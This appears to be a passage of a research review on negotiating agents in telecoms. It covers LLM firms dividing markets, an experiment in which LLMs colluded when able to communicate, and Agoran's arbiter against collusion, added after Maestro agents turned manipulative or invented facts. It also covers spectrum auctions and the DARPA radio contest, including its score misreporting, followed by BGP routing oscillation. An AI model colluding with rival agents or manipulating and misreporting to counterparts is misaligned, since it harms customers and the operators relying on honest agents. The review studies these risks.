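Agents may also divide a market instead of matching prices. *Institutional AI* (2026) builds on a 2024 experiment in which firms run by language models sold several products and chose how much of each to supply. Without exchanging messages, the firms divided the market by specialising in different products. If two operators divided routes or regions in this way, each would have a monopoly on its share.

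None of this required communication, but Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by the company Andon Labs in which language models that had a way to communicate used it to collude.

### Prototypes in which agents share one network

Telecom researchers want agents to communicate so that they can negotiate how to divide capacity. Their prototypes usually concern network slices. A slice is a share of one physical network, with its own performance guarantees, that a business customer or a virtual operator can rent.

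Chatzistefanidis, Nikaein and colleagues (2025), in *Agoran*, give each tenant of a network an agent and add a mediator that acts for the network's owner. A negotiation runs as follows:

1. Each tenant states its aims in ordinary words, for instance the best possible quality or the lowest cost. Its agent turns them into numerical limits.
2. An optimizer searches for ways to divide bandwidth, computing, transmission power and storage. It keeps only divisions in which no aim can improve without making another worse, and the mediator offers three of them.
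3. Each tenant's agent picks one and explains its choice. The mediator recommends a compromise.
4. When all agents accept the same offer, the network's controller puts it into effect.

Each decision gets a rule-based trust score that depends 85% on whether the agent's explanation is accurate and consistent, and 15% on the choice itself. Agreement with the mediator makes up a third of that 15%, so an agent that holds out for a better offer loses only 0.05 points out of 1. A separate arbiter compares messages with known patterns of collusion and resource hoarding. It can issue a warning or a fine that temporarily reduces an agent's influence. The researchers added these controls partly because agents in their earlier prototype, Maestro, could become manipulative or invent facts.

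Chatzistefanidis and colleagues compared the system with a fixed allocation on a private 5G test network, with signal conditions modelled on moving vehicles. Throughput was 37% higher in slices for mobile broadband, and delay was 73% lower in slices for urgent traffic. The network also used 8.3% less of its radio capacity. But a fixed allocation is an easy baseline to beat. The gains include whatever the optimizer and the live measurements would have achieved without bargaining, and the agents could only choose from offers that were already efficient.

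In *Symbiotic Agents* (2025), Chatzistefanidis and Nikaein again let tenants of one radio network bargain through a trusted mediator, this time over guaranteed data rates. Language models are unreliable with exact numbers, so an optimizer first calculates a plausible range for each bid, and the model chooses within it. This pairing cut decision errors to as little as a fifth of those a language model made alone. In a demonstration with several agents, excess use of radio capacity fell by about 44%. Small models could complete a control loop in 82 milliseconds, fast enough for a negotiated allocation to follow changes in traffic.

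*Toward an Unbiased Collective Memory for Efficient LLM-Based Agentic 6G Cross-Domain Management* (2025), by Chergui, Rezazadeh and colleagues, describes two agents that each represent one technical part of the same network slice. The radio agent tries to use less bandwidth to save energy. The agent for the nearby computing site tries to keep delay low and can run the site's processors faster. Both agents draw on a shared record of past negotiations, and they test proposals on a simulated copy of the network.

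Such a memory can mislead the agents. If it mostly returns recent or successful cases, they rarely see the settings that failed, so they don't learn how far they can safely cut bandwidth. Chergui and colleagues measure this bias as the difference B between the cases that the agents retrieve and a representative sample. They prove that the bias can raise the share of traffic that arrives too late by at most √(B/2), or 10 percentage points when B = 0.02. Errors in the simulated network add a similar term to this bound. Their corrected memory had less than a tenth of the bias of one that favours recent cases. Of six memory designs, it also brought the agents closest to the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximises the product of both sides' gains.

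Competing operators would hardly keep a joint record like this, since past offers reveal a firm's costs and priorities.

None of the three prototypes appears to test agents of rival network operators, the effect on what users pay, or what happens when an agent breaks a deal. Tenants in Agoran and Symbiotic Agents may well compete for customers elsewhere, but they rent from the same network, and its controller enforces their agreements. Two operators with separate networks have no common controller, so each could accept a deal and then transmit outside its share. Related designs don't test these things either. In *LLM-Based Agentic Negotiation for 6G* (2025), the agents of two competing slices exchange counter-offers until their shares of bandwidth and computing fit within the total. *AI-Native Orchestration in the 6G Continuum* describes agents at linked sites that trade "safe", "aggressive"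 and "balanced" proposals and concede more when the network is stable.

### A spectrum market with agents of separate operators

*BLAST* (Abognah and Basir, 2026) comes closest to an experiment on bargaining between rivals. Its agents, built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, represent four wireless operators that trade temporary rights to spectrum. One operator starts with 25 blocks of 10 MHz each, and the other three want to buy. A blockchain, a shared ledger that no single firm controls, records ownership and keeps bids secret until an auction closes. No comparable experiment on roaming or interconnection appears to exist.

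Abognah and Basir compared direct sales of spectrum with two kinds of sealed-bid auction. The winner pays its own bid in a first-price auction and the highest losing bid in a second-price auction. Under the second-price rule, a bidder acting alone does best to bid what the spectrum is worth to it. When the buyers valued spectrum differently, the second-price auction created the most surplus, $3,050, compared with $2,775 for direct sales and $2,600 for the first-price auction.

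The paper recommends the second-price auction and highlights that it captured up to 71% of the possible surplus. But that figure comes from the scenario in which all buyers valued spectrum equally, where the other two methods reached 75%. The percentages are also doubtful, because the possible surplus under the paper's formula should be $5,000 in every case (250 MHz at the top value of $20), yet the figures it uses range from $4,700 to $5,700.

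The experiment also provides little evidence about collusion, because the researchers gave the agents their bidding strategies. In the second-price auctions, they told the agents to bid close to true value. When all three buyers valued a megahertz at $20, they paid $20 and made no profit. Agents free to choose their own bids would have had the most to gain from keeping them low in this case. The auctions that Fish and colleagues ran suggest that a single sentence in the instructions can be enough to make agents do so.

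### Efficient deals and who gets the surplus

In wholesale agreements, two firms usually bargain over price and volume. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, studied such a negotiation between a buyer that knows its likely demand and a seller that does not. They ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba and compared the results with the theoretical equilibrium.

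The agents agreed in 98.9% of cases and achieved 95.4% of the highest possible joint profit, before accounting for delay. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the equilibrium. Under the experiment's discount factors, they lost between 21% and 34% of the possible profit to this delay. The weakest group of models also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest.

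Joint profit here means the combined profit of the two firms in the negotiation. Agents this good at finding it would probably also find a termination charge that raises both networks' profits at their customers' expense.

Among models from the same company, stronger ones took more of the surplus. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9% and the weaker GPT-5-mini got 35.2%. Liang and Xu cite a similar result from Anthropic's Project Deal, a trial in which agents traded employees' belongings and the more capable agents bought for less and sold for more. The advantage did not hold across companies. Alibaba's strongest Qwen model got only 27% of the surplus when it sold to other companies' models. When two copies of the same model bargained, the buyer got an average of 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. An operator that uses the same agent for both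 roles could therefore do well when buying roaming capacity and badly when selling it.

The discount factors in the instructions had a far larger effect, accounting for 90% of the variation in shares that the experiment could explain. Bargaining theory predicts that patience pays. In the economist Ariel Rubinstein's model, two players with discount factors δ₁ and δ₂ take turns making offers, and the one who starts receives

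(1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

of the surplus. If both factors are 0.9, the first player gets 53%. If the second player's factor is only 0.8, the first gets 71%. An operator can write a high discount factor into its agent's instructions whatever delay really costs it. In the experiment, however, each agent knew the other's factor, while a real rival would have to be convinced. If both operators made their agents more patient, neither would gain much of an advantage, and the talks could take longer.

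Language models also may not be the best software for routine trades. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) reports a tournament in a simulated freight market, where many shippers and carriers bargain at once and an algorithm then pairs them. Nine language models lost to the two strongest purpose-built programs in 32 of 36 comparisons and won none. One of the nine exceeded the 90-second time limit so often that it found a partner in only 2.5% of cases. All nine were open models small enough to run on one workstation, so leading commercial models might do better.

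The purpose-built programs also had weaknesses. One had been trained only on isolated negotiations. It beat all its rivals when carriers like itself were scarce, but when shippers were scarce, it won a customer in only 16% of negotiations, down from 62%. A wholesale carrier that tests its agent against one partner at a time could miss the same problem until capacity became plentiful.

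## The DARPA contest between rival radio networks in one band

The four operators in BLAST had different interests, but the same researchers wrote all their bidding strategies. In DARPA's Spectrum Collaboration Challenge, held from 2016 to 2019, separate teams each built a radio network and the software that ran it. The networks had to share one band without a central controller to divide it. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, awarded the winning team $2 million. According to its programme page, *Spectrum Collaboration Challenge*, the agency wanted radios that would adapt "collaboratively, rather than competitively". By the final, however, the scoring rewarded a good deal of competition.

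### Five networks in an emulated city

The matches took place in the Colosseum, an emulator with 128 radios. *Overview of the Colosseum* (Coleman, McKeever and colleagues, 2019) explains that the radios were real, but their signals passed through a machine that simulated transmission through the air. The machine calculated how each signal would reach every other radio, given the terrain, the buildings and the radios' movements. Teams could therefore test different software under the same conditions.

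Thirty teams signed up. Nineteen took part in the first event in 2017, fifteen in the second in 2018, and ten in the final in Los Angeles in October 2019. By then a match had five networks of ten radios each. In a scenario called Alleys of Austin, five squads of soldiers moved through a neighbourhood and shared 20 MHz, while their traffic grew in three stages from voice calls to video and large files. In another scenario, DARPA cut the band from 20 MHz to 10 and then to 5 while the networks were using it.

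One radio in each network, the gateway, exchanged messages with the other gateways over a separate wired link. The teams and DARPA had developed the message format together and called it the CIRN Interaction Language, where CIRN stands for "collaborative intelligent radio network". Each gateway reported the positions of its network's radios, the frequencies they used, how much of the network's traffic met the requirements and what score the network had to reach, according to *Reinforcement Learning for Mixed Cooperative/Competitive Dynamic Spectrum Access* by Bowyer, Greene and colleagues. They belonged to GatorWings, the University of Florida team that won the final.

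During a match, the networks had no access to each other's software or to the official scores. Shea, a leader of the GatorWings team, says in his talk *Dynamic Spectrum Sharing* that they could still work out some of what they were not told. His team's software recognised opponents from peculiarities in their messages, and every network could measure which frequencies were busy. Finding out who had caused interference was harder because a radio cannot receive while it transmits, as Koziol points out in a report on the first event. An agent using a trigger strategy would often have had to guess whether a rival had broken the rules.

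### How one network could hold back the other four

The organisers' software gave each network streams of traffic to carry, called flows. Each flow had its own minimum speed, maximum delay and point value. In the version of Alleys of Austin that Shea and Wong used in *A Deep Q-Learning Dynamic Spectrum Sharing Experiment*, a voice call needed 36.5 kilobits per second with a delay of at most 0.37 seconds. Once a network had met both requirements for ten seconds in a row, the call earned 4 points for each further second. If the network missed either requirement for even one second, the points stopped and the ten-second wait began again.

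Embedded Intelligence Research's *Deep Learning Collaborative Radios* (2020), the final report of Zylinium, a three-person start-up that came third, describes how networks were scored. Each of the five networks received its own score for a given second only if all five had passed a set threshold; otherwise, they all received the score of the worst one.

Suppose the threshold is 40, and network A can either take most of the band or leave more of it to the others:

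| | A | B | C | D | E | Points received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A takes most of the band | 80 | 55 | 50 | 45 | 25 | 25 each |
| A leaves more to the others | 60 | 58 | 54 | 50 | 42 | Each gets its own score |

A carries less traffic in the second row but receives 60 points instead of 25, so it benefits from helping E, but only until E reaches 40. After that, A loses points by leaving E any more spectrum. A's best plan is to expand until the weakest network is just above the threshold, and to retreat if that network falls below it.

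In the elimination rounds, DARPA added up each team's match scores and removed the weakest team. There were more teams than places in a match, so five networks that held each other below the threshold lost ground to the teams that were not playing. In the last round, the five remaining teams played in every match. DARPA now counted each team's rank in a match, so a low score shared by all five was a draw.

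This changed the incentives for network E, which ranks last in the second row of the table with 42 points. If E transmits across the whole band and pushes one rival below 40, every network receives the same low score and E is no longer last. Embedded Intelligence Research concludes that excessive aggression could not hurt a team in the final, even if it jammed all the others.

Jameel, Mohamed and colleagues (2020), who competed for Purdue University, take a different view of the scoring in *Deep Learning for Frame Error Prediction using a DARPA Spectrum Collaboration Challenge*. They write that no team could win "simply by being greedy". That is right for the elimination rounds. Even in the final a draw was not a win, but a team about to lose a match had every reason to prefer a draw to a loss. The leader of the runner-up, MarmotE, drew the same distinction between the stages in Vanderbilt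 University's *Vanderbilt team wins $1M in DARPA spectrum challenge finale*, saying that altruism was essential for surviving the eliminations and full competition was the winning strategy in the final.

### The rules that Zylinium wrote

Zylinium had designed its network to use as little spectrum as its traffic needed. Practice matches late in the contest showed that other teams were taking more than their share. The team had built, in its own words, "a samurai sword for what was shaping up to be a gunfight". It then added more aggressive modes, which the gateway switched on and off according to the scores that the networks reported:

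| Condition | Response |
|---|---|
| The lowest score is above 75% of the threshold | Use much more spectrum than the traffic needs, to disrupt other teams |
| Zylinium's own score is also below 80% of what it expects | Let several radios transmit at once, for a stronger signal and more interference to rivals |
| The lowest score falls below 75% of the threshold | Step down one level of aggression every three seconds |
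| Zylinium itself is last | Go to the highest level immediately, even if other teams are struggling |

The mode also determined which frequencies the network chose. At the lowest level, the network considered the requests of all teams and looked for the emptiest part of the band. At higher levels, it ignored the requests of teams above the threshold and avoided only the teams below it. This made collisions with strong rivals more likely, but those rivals could lose some traffic without lowering everyone's score.

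The last rule in the table could help the other teams in the elimination rounds, even though it looks hostile. If Zylinium was last and below the threshold, all five networks received its score, so they all gained when that score rose. In the final, the rule made sense for the selfish reason that applied to network E.

The 75% trigger is harder to justify. With a threshold of 40, Zylinium expanded as soon as the weakest network reached 30, when everyone was still receiving the worst score. Starting early helped somewhat because a flow had to run well for several seconds before it earned any points, but it also added interference just as the weakest network was approaching the threshold.

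Other teams wrote very similar rules. MarmotE used full power and all available spectrum when the others were above the threshold, and pulled back when they were below it. GatorWings adjusted how many channels it used. In matches against two opponents, it cut the number sharply if both were below the threshold and far behind, and raised it sharply if everyone was above the threshold and an opponent reported a higher score than its own. The top three teams could not see each other's software, but they arrived at similar behaviour because they were all working from the same scoring rules. Shea says a main lesson of the contest is that the reward structure drives how networks share.

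In the 2018 event, the Purdue team's software narrowed its channels whenever another network was doing worse. According to Purdue University's *Adaptive Wireless Networks for Spectrally Efficient Communication* (2020), some network was always struggling at the start of each stage. When Purdue's own performance dropped, the software widened the channels again, but by then rivals had claimed most of the band. For its second attempt, the team set a minimum channel width and improved how its radios coped with interference, and it passed the test.

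### A match that swung between 7 and 17 MHz

Embedded Intelligence Research published the log of a practice match in which five networks shared 20 MHz. One of them, Zylinium, normally used about 7 MHz. It expanded to about 17 MHz when the weakest network's reported score rose above 75% of the threshold, and cut back when the score fell again. This happened repeatedly in the first two of the match's three stages. A second network also alternated between moderate use and most of the band, but took longer to cut back.

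The rules can produce such a cycle by themselves:

1. The weakest network gets some clear spectrum and its score rises.
2. Its gateway reports the improvement, and the aggressive networks expand.
3. Their signals interfere with the weakest network, and its score falls.
4. The aggressive networks retreat, which frees the spectrum again.

Two networks that follow the same score also tend to expand together. If each takes 17 of the 20 MHz, they overlap on at least 14 MHz, so they interfere with each other as well as with the weakest network.

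The oscillation emerged from the interaction between agents that each responded sensibly to the latest scores. People wrote all of these rules, none of which includes an instruction to oscillate, and no agent learned to do so. Testing Zylinium's software against opponents whose behavior was fixed might never have revealed the pattern.

The log does not fully establish the third step. The weakest network's brief periods above the threshold coincided with Zylinium's widest use of the band, which Embedded Intelligence Research presents as proof that its rule was working. The same pattern would appear if Zylinium's expansion ended each of those periods. The second aggressive network was also expanding, the radios were moving and the traffic was changing, so data from a single match cannot separate these causes.

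In the third stage, the weakest network stopped reporting its score. Zylinium's software then no longer counted that network as part of the match and expanded when two other networks briefly passed the threshold. A fault in a message system could therefore deprive a network of the protection it most needed.

Purdue's records from the last two practice events before the final suggest how unsettled the band was. In the first, the team randomly varied its method of choosing channels to collect data. Each link between two of its radios changed channel 35 times on average, and 33% of the data frames its receivers detected were unreadable. In the second, when the method was fixed, each link still averaged 21 changes, and 27% of frames were unreadable. Jameel and colleagues do not say how many of these errors came from rivals rather than weak signals.

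Some scenarios also included an older system, such as a weather radar or a sensitive receiver, that all the networks had to protect. The total interference affected this system, so one network's restraint could benefit the others. When the system reported too much interference, Zylinium's radios sent only short control messages until the report cleared, then resumed as before. If Zylinium's traffic had pushed the total over the limit, resuming unchanged would do so again. Purdue's network lowered its power step by step, but never below a tenth of its usual level. Its designers assumed that other teams would also cut their power but might be slower, and they did not want their network to make the whole reduction alone.

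### Why networks hid their scores

A network below the threshold had to report its true score, but one above it could report just the threshold. Reporting a higher score could lead rivals to take its spectrum. GatorWings' software, for example, responded to a higher-scoring rival by expanding, and when it ran out of free channels, it took those of strong networks first. Shea and Wong later explained that this order gained capacity for GatorWings and also interfered with teams that were outperforming it.

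Hidden scores made the agents less accurate. When every network reported exactly the threshold score, GatorWings' software could not determine whether a rival had plenty of spectrum to spare or was about to drop below the threshold. It then added channels one at a time without a measure of the harm this caused.

A team could also gain by understating its score, because under rules like Zylinium's, rivals would have stepped back for any network that reported less than 75% of the threshold. Shea mentions some checks on whether reported scores and frequencies were true, so a team that tried this would have taken a risk. None of the teams' accounts describes a proven case.

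Many reports were still wrong. Bowyer and colleagues describe a match in which both opponents reported high scores but achieved low ones. GatorWings' software relied on these reports and took more channels, although the opponents needed help. Purdue's team found that other networks' reported positions and frequencies were often inaccurate. It admitted that its own reports were inaccurate too, because its gateway had to estimate what the other nine radios were doing. The team first blamed false positions on programming errors, but later concluded that DARPA was probably simulating failures of satellite navigation. It asked DARPA to check the accuracy of all reports. Honest mistakes in the contest could do the same damage as the lies that Etkin and colleagues proposed to punish permanently.

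### What the networks gained by sharing

Nobody measured how much the message channel helped in the contest itself, because DARPA provided no way to run the same matches without it. Zylinium compared its own software with and without the parts that used the messages, and reported a "huge performance improvement" with them on, but gave no figure.

In *SC2 CIL*, Stojadinovic, de Figueiredo and colleagues tested one function, the announcement of planned frequencies, in a much simpler experiment. Pairs of radios each chose one of 32 channels at random every second. If two pairs chose the same channel, they lost nearly all their data. In the version with announcements, a pair learned how many others had chosen its channel. It then transmitted with a probability of one half if there was one other pair, one third if there were two, and so on. Announcements raised throughput by 4 to 12%, with the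 largest gain when the band was most crowded.

These appear to be percentage points of the greatest possible throughput, so the relative benefit is larger than it sounds. When 40 pairs choose among 32 channels at random, a given pair has a channel to itself with probability (31/32)³⁹, or 29%. The rule for taking turns raises the expected success rate to about 43%, nearly one and a half times as high. The radios also made poor use of the information, because they could only wait and never moved to a free channel. With eight pairs and 32 channels, moving could have avoided every collision.

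At the 2018 event, DARPA compared automatic sharing with a fixed division of the band. In the final test, each of the top eight teams had to show that its network could carry more traffic than it would under a fixed plan, while the four other networks in the area also did better. Six teams passed and received $750,000 each, according to DARPA (2018). This is good evidence that the technology worked, but the test took place before DARPA introduced the more competitive scoring of the final year.

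RCR Wireless News' *DARPA's Spectrum Collaboration Challenge* made a much larger claim about the final, reporting that competitors had fitted 3.5 times as many wireless signals into the band as static or coarse sharing allows. The article gives no details of the comparison, and any such result depends heavily on the fixed plan. If each of five networks gets a fifth of the band and only one is busy, flexible sharing can give that network up to five times as much spectrum, but it can add little when all five are busy and close together. The 3.5-fold figure may be right for some matches, but it doesn't show what operators with full networks could expect.

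### How the winner chose its channels

Accounts of the winning network differ. DARPA (2019) credited GatorWings with an approach "one-step beyond basic rule-based systems" and said it used reinforcement learning to make the most of each available piece of spectrum. According to Shea's slides, the team's learning software could not keep up when rivals rapidly changed their strategies in the last few weeks, so the team switched to an expert system, which is a set of rules written by engineers. The team knew its own software best, so the written rules probably chose the channels in the final. DARPA may have been describing the team's earlier learning system.

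That system used SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning that updates its estimates from the action the agent takes next instead of the best one available. GatorWings trained a separate agent for each opponent it could recognise. Each agent took five inputs: its own score, the opponent's reported score, whether the opponent was the weakest in the match, how much spectrum the opponent used, and how much of that spectrum GatorWings was also using. It then chose how much of the opponent's spectrum to use. Even after the team rounded each input to a few values, the table of estimates had 80,000 states and 20 actions, or 1.6 million entries, compared with 3,375 for the pricing agents of Calvano and colleagues. The matches covered only some of these entries, and a neural network filled in the rest.

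Bowyer and colleagues compared the two methods in ten pairs of matches against the same opponents. The results were about equal in five pairs, the expert system did better in four, and the learning system did better in one. Ten pairs are too few to show which method is better, particularly as the networks could be in different positions in the two matches of a pair. Bowyer and colleagues suggest that the learning system sometimes used too many channels because aggressive channel use had worked well on average in training, when networks were often far enough apart not to interfere with each other.

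Learning had one advantage. In the match where both opponents overstated their scores, the learning agent took few channels, apparently because it had learned from earlier matches that their reports were unreliable. This made no difference to the result, which was very poor with either method.

The final ranking is weak evidence of which method was better. GatorWings narrowly escaped elimination twice and then beat MarmotE by one point. A member of MarmotE was surprised by how few matches the last round had and how much depended on the last match.

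### Learning agents with a common goal

Shea and Wong later returned to the Colosseum to test learning under easier conditions. They ran Alleys of Austin with five networks, all using the same radios and the same kind of deep Q-network. Each network's agent decided how many of the band's 20 channels to use, from none to all, and ordinary software chose which ones. The researchers set the threshold at the maximum possible score, so every network always received the score of the worst one, which removed any conflict between the agents' goals.

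After eight training runs, the agents scored an average of 16,751 in five test runs. The average was 11,313 when every network had a fixed share of four channels, so learning raised the score by 48%. A single network with the whole band to itself scored 26,058, which confirmed that the shortage of spectrum was mainly what limited the others.

The gain came from using the same frequencies in two places at once. Each agent usually chose five channels, so the five networks needed 25, but the band had only 20. In one run, without direction from a central controller, three networks that were close together settled on separate sets of five, while the two farthest apart shared the remaining five without interfering with each other.

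But four channels each is a weak alternative, because it rules out this kind of reuse. Since the agents mostly chose five, a simple rule of five channels each might have achieved much of the same gain, but Shea and Wong did not test it. The experiment shows that agents can find a good division through training, but not how much better they do than an engineer assigning channels from a map.

Even with identical software and a common goal, the networks sometimes disrupted each other. Each updated its plan every 11 seconds without waiting for the others, so channel assignments occasionally shifted before settling again. Flows on the affected channels lost their points and had to restart their 10-second wait. Shea and Wong attribute this to the separate timing of the decisions, not the learning method.

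### From contest teams to firms

Unlike most simulations, the contest tested networks from designers who did not share their software, used different radios and competed for large prizes. Their agents could still divide a band within seconds. Existing commercial shared bands rely on a central database, and Shea puts the response time of the main American one at a day. Several teams also changed their strategies in the final weeks, which gives a realistic picture of how quickly designers adapt to a reward.

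The contest's rewards were artificial. An operator does not receive its weakest rival's profit, and it may win customers when that rival's service gets worse. The concern for weak networks in the elimination rounds came from the scoring, and firms would not show it unless a contract or a regulator gave them a similar reason.

The aggression in the final does not carry over directly to operators either. Only rank mattered there, so a team could give up most of its traffic to turn a defeat into a draw. An operator that jammed a shared band in this way would lose revenue along with everyone else. But if a firm judged its agent against rivals, for example by market share or network speed ranking, the agent would have the same incentive as the last-placed team in the final. It could gain by making a rival's network worse even when its own did not improve.

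Operators also expect to deal with each other for years, while the finalists had only a few matches left and nothing to lose afterwards. In the repeated-game models, the threat of later retaliation sustains sharing, but that threat was weak in the last round. The teams did not pay for spectrum, build masts or set prices, so the contest provides no evidence on whether agents that learn to share a band would also learn to keep prices high.

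GatorWings' trouble with its learning software is more likely to recur in business. Commercial operators also replace their software, and a rival's update can suddenly make an agent's training out of date. GatorWings noticed the problem because it was studying its matches closely, and it had a set of written rules ready to use instead.

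## Oscillation between independently controlled networks

The routers of rival internet providers react to each other continuously, whereas the networks in the DARPA contest did so only during a match. The routers follow rules that providers mostly keep private. These rules can conflict so badly that the routers never settle on stable routes, even if each rule is sensible for the provider that wrote it. Software that moves traffic away from congestion can cause a similar problem that requires a different remedy.

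### How networks choose routes

Providers' routers use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell each other which addresses they can reach. Each announcement lists the networks that the traffic would cross on its way. Gao and Rexford (2001), in *Stable Internet Routing Without Global Coordination*, describe what a router does with one:

1. It discards the announcement if its own network is already on the list, which prevents loops.
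2. It applies the operator's import policy, which can reject the route or give it a number, the local preference.
3. Among all routes to the same destination, it picks the one with the highest local preference. Only if there is a tie does it pick the shortest list, and further rules break any remaining ties.
4. It applies the export policy, which determines which neighbours will hear of the chosen route, and adds its own network to the list.

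When a router changes its route, neighbours that relied on the old one have to choose again, and so do their neighbours. If every network chose the shortest route, this process would always end. But BGP compares routes by local preference before length, so an operator can favour a longer route that costs it less. BGP itself does not guarantee that the changes will then stop.

### Three networks with no stable choice

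*An Analysis of BGP Convergence Properties* (Griffin and Wilfong, 1999) presents a small system, called "bad gadget", that can never settle. Networks 1, 2 and 3 are linked to each other and to network 0, which holds the destination. Each can reach 0 directly but prefers to go through one particular neighbour (1 through 3, 3 through 2, and 2 through 1). It goes through that neighbour only while the neighbour is using its direct link to 0. Otherwise, it uses its own direct link.

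Feamster, Johari and Balakrishnan (2005), in *Stable Policy Routing with Provider Independence*, trace the start of the resulting cycle. In full, it looks like this:

| Event | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | direct | through 1 | direct |
| 1 sees that 3 is direct, and switches | through 3 | route lost | direct |
| 2 falls back on its own link | through 3 | direct | direct |
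| 3 sees that 2 is direct, and switches | route lost | direct | through 2 |
| 1 falls back on its own link | direct | direct | through 2 |
| 2 sees that 1 is direct, and switches | direct | through 1 | route lost |
| 3 falls back on its own link | direct | through 1 | direct |

The last row is the same as the first, so the cycle repeats. Changing the order of moves would not help, because no stable state exists. In a stable state, each network would go through its preferred neighbour exactly when that neighbour goes direct. Any two neighbours would therefore have to make opposite choices, which is impossible in a ring of three.

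Two networks that prefer each other's routes can settle, with one sending traffic directly to the destination and the other sending it through the first. They oscillate only if they keep switching at the same moment, and the cycle ends as soon as one switches alone. Either network can end up with the direct route, and both arrangements are stable, so the operators may not get the one they want. The ISP Column's *BGP Wedgies* (2004) describes configurations in which an unintended traffic pattern is as stable as the intended one.

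A single failure can create bad gadget, even though it looks contrived. In another of Griffin and Wilfong's examples, networks 1, 2 and 3 all reach a popular website through a fast fourth network and use each other as backups. When the fourth network's link to the website fails, the backup rules take effect and form the same ring. Network 1 still prefers 3 as its backup because its overworked staff have not updated the rule since an upgrade made the link to 2 faster. If they had, networks 1 and 2 would prefer each other and the routes could settle.

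Rivals could search their rules for such conflicts in advance, but they would have to disclose those rules. Griffin and Wilfong proved that deciding whether a set of rules has any stable outcome is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large case. Routers can also use flap damping, which means ignoring a route for a while if it changes too often, but this only slows the cycle. Staff who see a route changing repeatedly can't tell whether the cause is a policy conflict or a faulty router.

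In *The Stable Paths Problem and Interdomain Routing*, Griffin, Shepherd and Wilfong (2002) identified a pattern behind all such failures. In this pattern, called a dispute wheel, each network in a circle prefers a route through the next network to a route of its own. Without a dispute wheel, there is exactly one stable outcome and the routers always reach it. The paper's version of bad gadget has four networks around the destination and differs from a system with a stable outcome only in how one network ranks its routes. At the time, nobody knew whether policy conflicts had caused any of the instability that researchers had measured on the internet.

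### Why ordinary contracts usually prevent the conflict

Gao and Rexford suggested that business contracts might explain why no such conflict had come to light. Where neighbouring networks are either peers or a paying customer and its provider, the routes always settle if three conditions hold:

- No network is a customer of its own customer, either directly or through a chain of contracts.
- A network announces its own addresses and its customers' routes to all its neighbours, but it announces routes learned from a provider or peer only to its customers.
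- A network prefers any route through a customer to any route through a peer or provider.

Firms have reasons to meet all three conditions without being told to. A regional network usually buys service from a national one, and the reverse would be unusual. A network that announced one provider's routes to another would carry traffic between them without being paid. A network also saves money by sending traffic through a customer, because it does not have to pay the customer.

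The proof follows the routes outward from the destination. The destination's providers learn of a customer route and prefer it to any route from a peer or provider. Their own providers settle next, and so on up the hierarchy. Each network's choice at this stage depends only on networks below it, and no network is indirectly its own provider, so the process ends. Networks without a customer route then choose among the routes of their peers and providers, and these choices settle from the top down. The result holds for any starting point and any order of updates, and it still holds if any network or link disappears.

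Bad gadget cannot meet these conditions. Suppose network 0 is a customer of the other three. Network 1 may then prefer a route through network 3 only if network 3 is also its customer. By the same reasoning, network 2 must be a customer of network 3, and network 1 must be a customer of network 2. Network 1 would therefore be an indirect customer of itself.

Real contracts do not always fit the scheme. Feamster and colleagues describe a case from 2001, after the provider PSINet ended its peering with AboveNet. AboveNet restored the connection by buying service from Verio, but only for routes to PSINet and its customers. Because Verio now passed on those routes, it had to count AboveNet as a customer. Under the third condition, Verio then had to prefer AboveNet's routes for other destinations as well, even if it had better ones. An operator that kept its old preferences after such a deal would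 lose the guarantee of stability.

Feamster and colleagues also proved that if operators can rank routes independently and hide any route from any neighbour, routing is certain to settle only if they rank routes more or less by length. According to *There's something about MRAI*, a paper on the minimum pause between a router's announcements, networks that meet the Gao-Rexford conditions are certain to settle but can go through exponentially many route changes first.

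### Two senders and two links

Designers of internet routing protocols long avoided choosing routes by load because they feared oscillation. But many organisations now buy connections from several providers and use software that moves their traffic to whichever connection performs best.

Suppose two operators each send 40 units of traffic and can use either of two links, each with a capacity of 60. Both start on the upper link, which receives 80 units and drops 20. Each agent sees 60 units free on the lower link, enough for its 40, and moves its traffic there. The lower link now drops 20 units and the upper one is empty, so both agents move back. They lose a quarter of their traffic in every round, although the two links together could carry all of it.

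Now suppose that each agent on an overloaded link moves with a probability of one half in each round. The chance that exactly one of them moves is also one half, so this takes two rounds on average. Each link then carries 40 units, and neither agent has a reason to move again. If the agents instead move with probability p, the chance that exactly one moves in a given round is 2p(1 − p). This is highest at p = 0.5, so agents that move more or less often than that take longer to separate. At p = 0.1 or p = 0.9, the average is 5.6 rounds.

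When there are many senders, the probability of switching links usually has to be lower. If 55 of 100 equal senders are on one link and about half of those 55 move to the other, the split goes from 55–45 to roughly 28–72. If only a tenth of the 55 move, the links end up almost even.

Randomness helps here because a stable division exists and the agents only have to find it. Bad gadget has none, so random delays would change the timing of the cycle without ending it.

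### Route controllers that follow each other

*Avoiding Oscillations due to Intelligent Route Control Systems* (Ruomei Gao, Dovrolis and Zegura, 2006) simulates route controllers, the software that switches an organisation's traffic between its providers. All the controllers send traffic to the same destination network, which has several incoming links.

A single controller can oscillate between paths if it ignores the effect of its own traffic. Suppose its current path loses 1% of the data and another path loses none. The controller switches, its traffic overloads the new path, and the old one now looks better. It can avoid this by measuring how much spare capacity each path has. If it sends 5 megabits per second and the other path has only 4 to spare, it should stay on its current path.

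Controllers that choose links by spare capacity alone can oscillate when several decide at about the same time. In the simulations, each controller averaged ten measurements over one second before deciding. If one controller switched links just before another decided, nine of the second controller's ten measurements were already out of date, so it could switch too. In one run, 20 controllers with randomly spread starting times still synchronized and switched back and forth between two links every two seconds.

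The main experiments had 100 sources of traffic and two or four links, with a total capacity 5% or 25% above the average traffic. Controllers directed half or 90% of the traffic. When the remaining traffic was steady, controllers that always switched to the best path lost at least about ten times as much data as those that randomised their switching. Any switching probability between 0.1% and 10% kept losses near the minimum, but losses rose sharply above 20%. Random waiting times worked about as well. Never switching also worked about as well, which means that randomisation mainly prevented the controllers from doing harm.

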